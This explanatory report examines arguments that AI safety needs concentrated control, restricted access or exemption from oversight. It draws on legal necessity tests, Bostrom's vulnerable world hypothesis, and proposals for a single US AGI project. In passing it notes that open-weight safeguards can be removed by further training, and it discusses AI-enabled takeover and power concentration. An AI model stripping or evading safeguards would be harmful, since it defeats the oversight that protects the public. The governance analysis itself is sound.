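# Claims that AI safety requires concentrated control, restricted access or exemption from oversight

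## What a claim of necessity says and how to test it

Some governments, companies and researchers argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be safe only if few people control it, if few people can use it, or if the people in charge are exempt from outside scrutiny. Examples range from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's general argument about dangerous technologies to the US government's restrictions on particular AI models in 2026. These are all necessity claims, meaning claims that nobody can keep a grave harm acceptably unlikely without one particular measure. They are stronger than claims that a measure would help. Opponents often accept the danger but dispute the remedy, and some would rather spread control over AI more widely.

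### Frontier AI and three ways to restrict it

The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, and a general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing code and answering medical questions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and also includes specialised models and the systems that developers build on top of them. Under either definition the boundary moves, so by next year this year's frontier models will be ordinary and a rule for frontier models will cover different ones.

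How much a developer can control depends on where the model runs. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numerical parameters set in training. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can log those requests, refuse some, fix a fault for everyone at once or close an account. With open weights, anyone can download the weights, then run and modify the model privately.

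The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes the benefits and risks of open weights and hosted access. Open weights let outside researchers look for flaws, small developers adapt a model to a minority language, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. They also let malicious users remove the safeguards through further training, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Under hosted access, a thief could still copy the weights. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but the report cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. It also sets out seven grades of access, from models closed to all outsiders to full release with code and data, so there are usually options between the two.

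Three kinds of measure are at issue:

- Concentrated control: one body, or very few, decides who may build or use the most capable AI. Example: a treaty gives a single international laboratory the sole right to train such models.
- Restricted access: only chosen people or organisations may use a model that exists. Example: a company offers a model with strong hacking skills only to firms that defend computer networks.
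- Oversight exemption: an AI developer or user is free from a law, inspection or disclosure that would otherwise apply. Example: a statute requires safety audits of AI systems but excuses the armed forces.

The controller is the company, state or international body that holds concentrated control. The measures can be combined, as when a government runs the only permitted project and keeps inspectors out.

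### The argument and its six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Harm premise: the AI in question could cause, or help someone cause, grave harm.
2. Spread premise: the harm becomes likely if many people or projects have the AI.
3. Effectiveness premise: the proposed measure would in fact make the harm less likely.
4. No-alternative premise: no less restrictive measure would do the job well enough.
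5. Safe-controller premise: the dangers that the controller creates are smaller than those it removes.
6. Secrecy premise: outside scrutiny of the controller would itself defeat the purpose of the measure.

Conclusion: the measure is necessary, and those who have the power to adopt it should do so.

The two halves of that conclusion rest on different premises. If the danger is real, grows with the number of holders, and can't be contained by a milder measure, then safety requires at least this much restriction. To show that the measure would work and would do less harm than the danger itself, an advocate also needs the effectiveness and safe-controller premises. Readers can easily miss this gap when a writer establishes the harm premise at length and takes the no-alternative premise for granted, because the argument seems finished.

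The case for concentrated control needs every premise except the one about secrecy, which it needs only if the controller also asks to operate in secret. It depends most on the premise that the controller is safe, because no rival could check a body that alone holds the most capable AI.

A claim that safety requires restricted access must pass the same five tests. The dangers posed by the controller are usually smaller, but they remain. Whoever picks the users can favour friends, and the chosen users gain an advantage over everyone else. Restriction also works only for a limited time when other developers are close behind. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a company that withheld its own weights could expect to delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it.

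The case for an exemption from inspection or disclosure depends on the secrecy premise. Secrecy also makes the safe-controller premise harder to support, because outsiders would find out through inspection whether the controller is safe. The spread premise matters only where scrutiny would leak dangerous knowledge to more people. Companies that want an exemption from another kind of law, such as competition law, do not need to argue for secrecy. They have to show that the law blocks a measure for which the remaining premises hold, and that no lawful alternative would work.

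### Helpful, necessary and sufficient

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are both necessary for human life because it cannot exist without them. Neither is sufficient, because a person with plenty of both can still starve. Calling a measure helpful is a weaker claim than calling it necessary or sufficient. A helpful measure lowers a risk, but other measures might lower it as much.

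Suppose the feared harm is a pathogen that terrorists design with an AI model's help. Keeping the model's weights private may well help. It is not sufficient if someone steals them or if an older, freely available model is good enough. It is not necessary if the firms that make DNA to order can lower the risk enough by screening out dangerous sequences. A critic who relies on screening must meet the same standard of proof as an advocate of closed weights. Bengio and colleagues list such screening among society's defences and report that little concrete evidence exists on how well most of these defences work against AI-related harms.

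No measure brings the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide what counts as "low enough". Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether a measure is necessary because they tolerate different levels of risk. International trade law makes this choice explicit. *Trade and the environment*, a study of the World Trade Organization (WTO), describes members' right to protect the environment at the level they consider appropriate. The judgment also depends on the baseline. One common test is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that each release in a series can pass that test while the total risk climbs.

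A necessity claim is too vague to check unless it states both a ceiling on risk and a period, because risk accumulates over time. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% each year, independent from one year to the next, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 4.9% after five years, 9.6% after ten and 39.5% after fifty. Someone with a ceiling of 5% would need no new measure for a five-year period but would need one for a six-year period, even if the technology stayed the same. The controller's own risk of going bad accumulates in the same way, so a case for six months of emergency powers does not justify permanent ones.

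### Two tests from law

Judges have long heard officials claim that they had no choice. Two legal tests are useful here, though lawyers did not develop them for frontier AI and the comparison is this report's own.

#### Proportionality

The European Court of Justice's *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990) summarizes the proportionality test. A ban on an economic activity must be suitable for a legitimate aim. Where several suitable measures exist, the authorities must choose the least onerous. The disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* (2012), the court already counted proportionality among the general principles of Community law. The first requirement, suitability, corresponds to the effectiveness premise, and the second,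 least restrictive means, to the no-alternative premise. The third, fair balance, partly overlaps with the safe-controller premise but is broader because it counts every serious disadvantage of the measure, not only abuse by whoever runs it.

British courts ask the same questions about security measures. In the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the Treasury had restricted an Iranian bank's access to British financial markets over an alleged link to Iran's nuclear programme. The Treasury lost, and the majority objected that other Iranian banks in a similar position had not been restricted. A government that restricted one company's AI model while equally capable ones stayed on sale would invite the same objection.

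The search for a milder measure has limits. In that case, Lord Reed framed the question as whether one was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) stresses his warning that courts should not redraw every line a legislature has drawn. WTO law has a similar limit. In a dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the ban counted as provisionally "necessary" because none of the less restrictive alternatives that the European Communities suggested was "reasonably available", according to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties.

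In *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), the UK Supreme Court split over how closely a court should examine a government's claim that a measure is necessary. The government had frozen the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, as part of its sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Four judges upheld the freeze. They held that a vital aim can justify a measure whose link to that aim is less direct, accepted that nobody could easily tell whether any one sanction was working, and noted that the lawyers challenging the freeze had named no milder measure. Lord Leggatt dissented, saying that the government bore the burden of persuasion and that its reasons were flimsy.

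The majority's approach is awkward when applied to AI. If a weaker link between a measure and its result is acceptable when the danger is graver, an advocate who invokes the gravest danger has to prove the least about whether the measure works. Lord Leggatt's allocation of the burden seems the better guide where a measure would be hard to undo.

#### The plea of necessity

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The General Assembly only took note of them, but lawyers generally regard them as customary law. Article 25 covers a state that admits breaking an obligation but pleads necessity. Its act must have been the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it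 owed the obligation, or of the international community. A state that contributed substantially to the situation cannot plead necessity. *Necessity (as a defence)*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes this plea from "military necessity", a concept in the law of war.

"Only way" is a much stricter standard than proportionality. A plea of necessity fails if another lawful means exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and cooperation with other states counts as a means. Hungary pleaded necessity after it abandoned its share of a Danube dam project that it had agreed to by treaty. The International Court of Justice accepted that the plea exists in law, but rejected Hungary's because it was not convinced that abandoning the work was the only course open, and because Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The court added that a state is not the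 sole judge of its own necessity.

In 1967, Britain had a better case for necessity when it bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker wrecked off Cornwall. It set fire to the remaining oil only after other remedies had failed. No state protested, and governments later agreed a convention to cover such emergencies.

Article 25 handles uncertainty in a way that suits AI. Merely fearing a peril is not enough. A distant peril can count as imminent if it is no less certain for being far off, and scientific doubt does not rule out the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Once the necessity ends, so does the excuse, and the obligation applies again.

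The rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency is harder to apply to AI. A company that races to build a dangerous model and then asks for special treatment because the race is dangerous closely resembles such a state. But the public faces the same danger whoever caused it, and refusing a measure that works would punish the public. A contributor's role is better treated as a reason to demand independent evidence and to keep the contributor from profiting from the remedy.

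### An example with invented numbers

A simple example compares three ways of handling a powerful model over a fixed period. Under open access, anyone can download it. Under regulated access, several licensed companies host it for customers whose identities they check, and inspectors visit the companies. Under central control, one body holds it and decides who may use it. The example assumes that only two disasters are possible, misuse by outsiders and abuse by those in control. It also assumes that they are equally bad and that at most one of them can happen, so their probabilities can be added.

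| Arrangement | Misuse | Abuse by those in control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Regulated access | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Central control | 4% | 5% | 9% |

An advocate who compares central control with open access has a good case, 9% against 11%. Central control takes away six points of misuse risk and adds four points of abuse, so the safe-controller premise holds. Set it beside regulated access and the premise fails: central control now removes one point and adds three. The controller is no more dangerous than before; only the comparison has changed. (If the two disasters were independent instead, the totals would be 10.9%, 6.9% and 8.8%, in the same order.)

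Suppose a government sets a ceiling of 4.5% on the risk of misuse. Only central control meets it, so central control looks necessary, although it is more dangerous overall than regulated access, because the ceiling excludes the risk of abuse. If the ceiling is instead 8% on the total risk, including abuse, only regulated access passes. At 10% both pass, and central control fails the no-alternative premise because regulated access is less restrictive and safe enough. At 6% none of the three options passes, and the government must either find a fourth or admit that it will tolerate more risk.

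With these figures, regulated access carries a total risk of 7%, and central control carries a 4% risk from misuse plus the risk of abuse. Central control is therefore safer only if its risk of abuse is below 3%. Nobody has measured a risk of this kind, so an honest advocate on either side would have to defend a range.

Lord Leggatt's dissent in the UK Supreme Court raises a deeper objection to the sums. He denied that any common metric lets a judge weigh benefits to the community against a wrong to an individual. He allowed that cost-benefit analysis may suit decisions about the community's overall interest, so his objection may not apply to adding up two risks of public catastrophe. It is less clear that the addition is still justified once central control means denying particular people the use of their property or their freedom to publish. The table also leaves out how hard either choice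 is to reverse. Nobody can recall published weights, and a controller that has gone bad may be very hard to remove.

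## Bostrom's vulnerable world argument

The broadest argument for concentrated control concerns technology in general, with AI as one example among several. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers inventions that would make mass destruction easy or tempting. He argues that civilisation probably could not withstand such an invention with institutions like today's, and that a general defence would require far more intensive policing and far stronger global governance than the world has ever had.

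### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

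Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep the discovery secret without revealing it to them. If the US government had closed every physics department, the expelled researchers would have wondered why. Some would have worked it out, and eventually one would have published it, perhaps to impress colleagues or to protest the ban. The authorities could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but not every shard of glass. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, nobody uses electricity,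 and the state relies on paid informers, frequent house raids and on-the-spot executions.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade.

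The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every grave crime. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Most people and states respond to ordinary self-interest, but a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

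### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom gives each kind of vulnerability a nickname from an imagined case:

- Easy nukes: individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction. Either attacks are so easy that hundreds of people each destroy a city, or they are harder but a single success kills billions.
- Safe first strike: a few powerful actors, usually states, gain both the means of devastation and a strong incentive to use it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which whichever side attacked first could have wiped out the other's missiles and submarines.
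- Worse global warming: a great many people each profit from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. In the imagined case, emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- Surprising strangelets: well-meaning people who are not racing anyone cause devastation by accident, for instance through a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

The spread premise, that harm becomes likely if many people have a technology, fits the easy-nukes case best. In the safe-first-strike case, two holders are enough to make harm likely. Bostrom places AI mainly among the dangers between powerful actors. He lists it as a possible source of a safe first strike, and in an endnote he describes a race to build superhuman AI in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to a more reckless developer.

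### Why policing and global governance carry the case

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He finds only limited promise in restricting technology or changing motives.

Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger, but it is not a lasting solution where attack remains easier than defence.

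Bostrom thinks changing people's motives would do little against easy nukes. Halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a thousand or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of that range, halving the number of attackers covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a step. That would avert devastation in about 10% of cases if the range spans three steps, and about 5% if it spans six.

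That leaves policing, which deals with individuals, and global governance, which deals with states. Some dangers would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for privacy would endanger everyone else, and some authority would have to overrule it. An authority that powerful comes close to being a singleton, which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. The later vulnerable world argument does not depend on which, and Bostrom accepts that a dominant superpower could in theory fill this role.

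Bostrom's case for the no-alternative premise depends on his demand for a *general* defence against inventions that nobody can yet name. Narrower measures may work against a particular danger, and he suggests several for biotechnology, including background checks on laboratory staff and a rule that only a few closely monitored firms may synthesise DNA. Anyone who cites him in favour of centralising control over one technology therefore has to show that narrower measures would fail for it.

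### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with a scheme he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around their neck. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can conceal identities until an investigation needs them. Both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

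Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He does not estimate what it would cost today. He adds that savings on crime, courts and prisons could make the system pay for itself, but his calculation does not account for harm from its abuse.

Readers disagree about how much of this Bostrom recommends. He chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He thinks the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether the reasons against are stronger. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he told a TED conference that both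 remedies carry "massive risks".

In his summary for policymakers, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with "easy nukes" inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some scenarios before the invention arrives. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that critics often misread Bostrom. On the commenter's reading, he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom's claim is conditional, but this reading is slightly too narrow because the condition covers a whole class of inventions.

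He also says he has written almost nothing about the drawbacks of the two remedies because he thinks they are well known. His argument therefore does not defend the safe-controller premise, and without that premise, no conclusion follows about what anyone should do.

### The arithmetic of many holders

Bostrom observes in an endnote that as the number of people who can independently take an action grows, the probability that at least one of them takes it approaches certainty. If each of *n* holders of a technology has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

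Suppose *p*, the chance that any one holder causes a catastrophe, is one in a million. With a million holders, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With fifty equally trustworthy holders, it is about 0.005%. This is the strongest form of the spread premise, because it does not assume that the average person is dangerous.

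The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| A million holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance | 63% |
| Fifty holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance | 0.005% |
| A million holders, but only 1,000 have the skill to succeed | 0.1% |
| A million holders, and defenders stop 90% of attempts | 9.5% |
| A million holders, and defenders stop 99% of attempts | 1.0% |
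| Fifty holders, each with a 2% chance | 64% |

The row about skill assumes that able people are no more or less malicious than others. Bostrom emphasises ease of use because a technology that is easy to use raises the figure back towards 63%. The effect on defence is harder to judge. Some of the million holders would use the technology to protect people, so cutting their number to fifty might weaken defence as well as attack. But Bostrom warns that some weapons may have no good defence, and even a 1% chance is alarming when one successful attack could kill billions.

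The last row represents a small number of governments with strong incentives to strike first. Fifty holders in that position are as dangerous as a million ordinary people, and cutting their number to ten would still leave an 18% chance.

The formula also assumes that holders act independently. If a war or a new ideology prompted many of them to act at once, attempts would cluster. For the same average risk per holder, clustering makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens but more likely that several happen together.

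The largest omission is the risk from the controller, the body that restricts the technology to fifty people. If the controller could also cause an equally bad disaster, restriction is safer than a million holders with no defence against them unless the controller's probability of doing so is close to 63%. If defenders stop 99% of the million holders' attempts, restriction is safer only if that probability is below about 1%. Judging whether restriction is safer therefore requires estimates of how well defence works and how often controllers cause disasters, as well as the contrast between 63% and 0.005%.

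### Stable totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan had argued eleven years earlier that the remedy might be a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, concludes that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were not bound to be short-lived. Nazi Germany fell only because it was defeated in war. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions starved.

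In Caplan's account, succession weakened these regimes. Khrushchev softened Stalin's system, Deng dismantled much of Mao's, and Gorbachev's reforms ended in the Soviet collapse. New leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has done, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind rivals that may one day overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would avoid both problems, because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without any rival to overthrow it.

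This reasoning is a stronger objection to global governance than to surveillance. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because frightened populations rarely threatened it. He worries more about technologies that could keep secret doubters out of the ruling party or keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of countries does not decrease and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. If unification itself causes that difference, a world government would have to remove about 25 percentage points of equally grave risk over the millennium to be justified on safety grounds alone. Caplan admits that his estimates involve guesswork. He wrote for Econlib in 2008 that he had never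 lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

Bostrom had already conceded part of the objection in his paper on the singleton. He notes that a badly governed state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or learn from better neighbours, whereas in a bad singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* similarly argues that citizens could not leave a world government whose policies harmed them.

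Caplan reports that Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically and that the danger was that it would decay later. Bostrom had also described an undemocratic route, in which one country uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue the rest. Caplan thought it very unlikely that any country could keep a monopoly on such a breakthrough for long enough to do this.

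In his 2019 paper, Bostrom adds two replies about surveillance. A system built carefully in calm times might keep a government from building a cruder one in a panic. Designers could also require the system to have permission from several independent parties before it operates. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work, and warns that others might subvert a well-intentioned project. The safeguards look weakest where his argument most depends on them, because an authority strong enough to overrule every state could probably also replace the parties whose permission it needs.

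Ćirković, an astronomer who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppression radicalises people, so creeping totalitarianism would enlarge the apocalyptic residual and make the world more vulnerable. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution.

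Whether this vicious circle defeats the purpose of surveillance depends on how many would-be attackers surveillance adds and what share of the total it stops. If surveillance doubles the number of would-be attackers but stops half of them, the danger stays the same. If it doubles the number but stops 99%, the danger falls by 98%. Ćirković cites a fictional case and scholarship on totalitarian ideology as evidence for the effect, but does not estimate its size.

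Caplan accepts that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He objects that people have often wrongly believed they were in that position.

### Possible and actual vulnerability

The easy bomb example shows that physics could have allowed a technology that present institutions could not contain, but not that such a technology exists or that anyone will find it. Bostrom agrees, so he presents the vulnerable world as a hypothesis rather than a finding.

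The fact that no black ball has been drawn so far does little to settle whether one will be, because the estimated risk depends heavily on what a person believed beforehand. Suppose that every draw from the urn has the same unknown chance of being black, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible at the start. After *n* harmless draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), so after a thousand harmless draws, the next thousand carry a risk of almost 50%. Someone who started with even odds that the urn contained no black balls, and otherwise made the same assumptions, would put that risk at about 1 in 2,000.

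Neither calculation allows for inventions that grow more dangerous as they grow more powerful. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response published before Bostrom's final version, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of that trend and warned against relying too much on governance. Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) relaxes the hypothesis's assumptions one by one, weighs the costs and benefits of surveillance, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not currently a good idea.

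Ćirković proposes finding the black balls in advance by mapping possible technologies and the links between them, so that governments could steer research away from the dangerous branches. This would replace some guesswork with evidence, but he is too generous to his own proposal when he puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that such a map is feasible. It deserves the same scrutiny as Bostrom's. A detailed map would also show malicious people where to look, much as Szilard's warning would have done.

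The political scientists Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry object to treating a possible catastrophe as an emergency. In *Existential security* (2023) they distinguish a threat, which implies a direct chain of events leading to harm, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Governments have traditionally justified exceptional measures by pointing to threats. If risks can justify them too, such measures have no obvious limit, and powerful states may pursue their own interests in the name of humanity. They treat Bostrom's paper as an uncritical embrace of this logic. Ćirković replies that they misunderstand Bostrom, because the measures he proposes increase only in proportion to the danger. This answers the charge that Bostrom favours surveillance whatever the danger, but does not settle who would measure the danger or whether anyone could challenge the result.

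Bostrom's best reply to those who would wait for proof is that a worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build, while a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving most of it unused. He acknowledges that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and carries a risk even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

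The reply is a good reason to prepare for disasters before they happen. But a captured world government could also arrive with little warning and be impossible to undo, so the same caution counts against building the systems that would make one possible. Choosing between the two dangers requires evidence of how likely each is, which a thought experiment cannot provide. Evidence is easier to gather about a particular technology, because investigators can test what it does, ask who would gain the ability to cause harm, and try milder controls. Bostrom himself suggests that practical efforts might begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear.

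## A single national project to build the most capable AI

Some supporters of concentrated control want the United States to merge its leading AI developers into one government-directed project. They usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The proposal is narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only one technology. Critics can also weigh it against a specific alternative, in which several companies develop AI under government regulation.

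Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at every cognitive task, and superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people. Development is "centralised" if a single project does all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a frontier model acquires most of its abilities. Government approval of each company's training runs would not meet this definition alone.

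### How the idea reached Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a single national project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and he released the essay on 4 June 2024, according to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI companies might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge and work for the Department of Defense much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and that a few hundred researchers might move to a secure site. He did not expect the state to own the companies outright.

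He gives four main reasons:

- Security: a private company probably cannot keep its model weights from China's intelligence services once stealing them becomes their top priority. The government would have to vet and monitor staff and physically protect the data centres.
- Command: superintelligence could give a chief executive the power to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and military norms have long restrained the US armed forces, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested".
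- Safety: companies that race one another may skip precautions. A merged project could spend part of its lead on solving safety problems.
- International order: the US would need to pool its chips and scientists to stay ahead of authoritarian states and to enforce limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

Aschenbrenner argues that there is no alternative to a government project because he expects AI to develop quickly. He thinks regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but in his scenario AI systems automate AI research, the situation changes every week, and leaders have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. He admits that he is not confident a government project would make those decisions well.

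He also says that his main claim is a forecast, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such forecasts help bring about the dangerous world they describe. Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind the timetable. Even an accurate forecast would not show that safety requires a single national project, because governments often do things that safety does not require.

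In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) added an argument based on espionage, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI lab in the US. If that is true, the labs need better security immediately, whoever runs them.

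The US government has not merged the companies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the order as the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier development, so revoking it moved policy away from state control. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and likened it to the Manhattan Project, but it is a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The government restricted particular models in 2026, but as of December 2026 rival companies still train the leading American ones.

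The president may already have the power to go further. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential goods. It could in effect stop rival training runs, without nationalising any company, by claiming enough AI chips for its own project. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that this use of the act is open to dispute, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

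### What merging would change

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, compared one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note that they updated in March 2025. They examined four effects:

| Factor | Effect of merging | How sure the authors are |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | Less racing | Probable, but perhaps a small change |
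| Racing with China | More or less racing | Very unsure; they guess more |
| Information security | Weights are harder to steal but more tempting | Unsure of the net effect |
| Concentration of power | More concentrated | Probable; the amount depends on the project's design |

Merging AI developers into a single project would remove commercial rivalry, which can push developers to neglect safety. But teams inside it might still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also has some good effects. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

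The effect on China is harder to predict. A faster American project could reduce racing, because a larger US lead would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Pooling every Western chip might provide that speed. But a government project would probably be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers or even blockading Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause, however large the lead.

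Suppose that the US is 24 months from AGI and China is 36 months away, so the US leads by 12 months. If the US merges its AI projects and cuts its time by a quarter, to 18 months, its lead grows to 18 months. If China then merges its projects too and also cuts its time by a quarter, to 27 months, the US lead shrinks to 9 months. China would need to cut its time by only a sixth, to 30 months, to bring the lead back to 12. An advocate of merging therefore has to show that it would help the US considerably more than it would help China.

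Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for a single project is information security. One project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for each, and closer help from the intelligence services. It would also be a more tempting target, which China might attack earlier and harder. If the project became large enough, its extra staff and buildings could outweigh the benefit of having fewer systems to defend. Hadshar and Davidson think merging projects is more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing the model's weights than to stop China, which has great skill and a strong motive.

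Companies do seem to need government help with security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that in September 2024 no company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Only the top two levels protect against determined states. Better security might require staff to work in windowless rooms, give up their personal devices and disclose their finances and sexual preferences. No company wants to impose such rules while its competitors do not, and US law generally forbids private employers to exclude non-citizens unless the government requires it. This is a good argument for compulsory security standards. It supports a merger only if the government could secure one project but not three. Hadshar and Davidson, who say they are not security experts, see no reason in principle why that would be so.

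Concentration of power is their deciding reason against merging. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, since there is only one president. Its designers could add checks and balances, or let companies adapt and sell its models, but these would be policies that a later leader could cancel, whereas a company in a competitive market shares its products because it would otherwise lose business.

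Hadshar and Davidson conclude most firmly that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, and that nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would be harmful on balance. They think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. They also think that both a single project and several need a competent government to go well, so a government that can't regulate three companies is unlikely to be good at running one superintelligence project.

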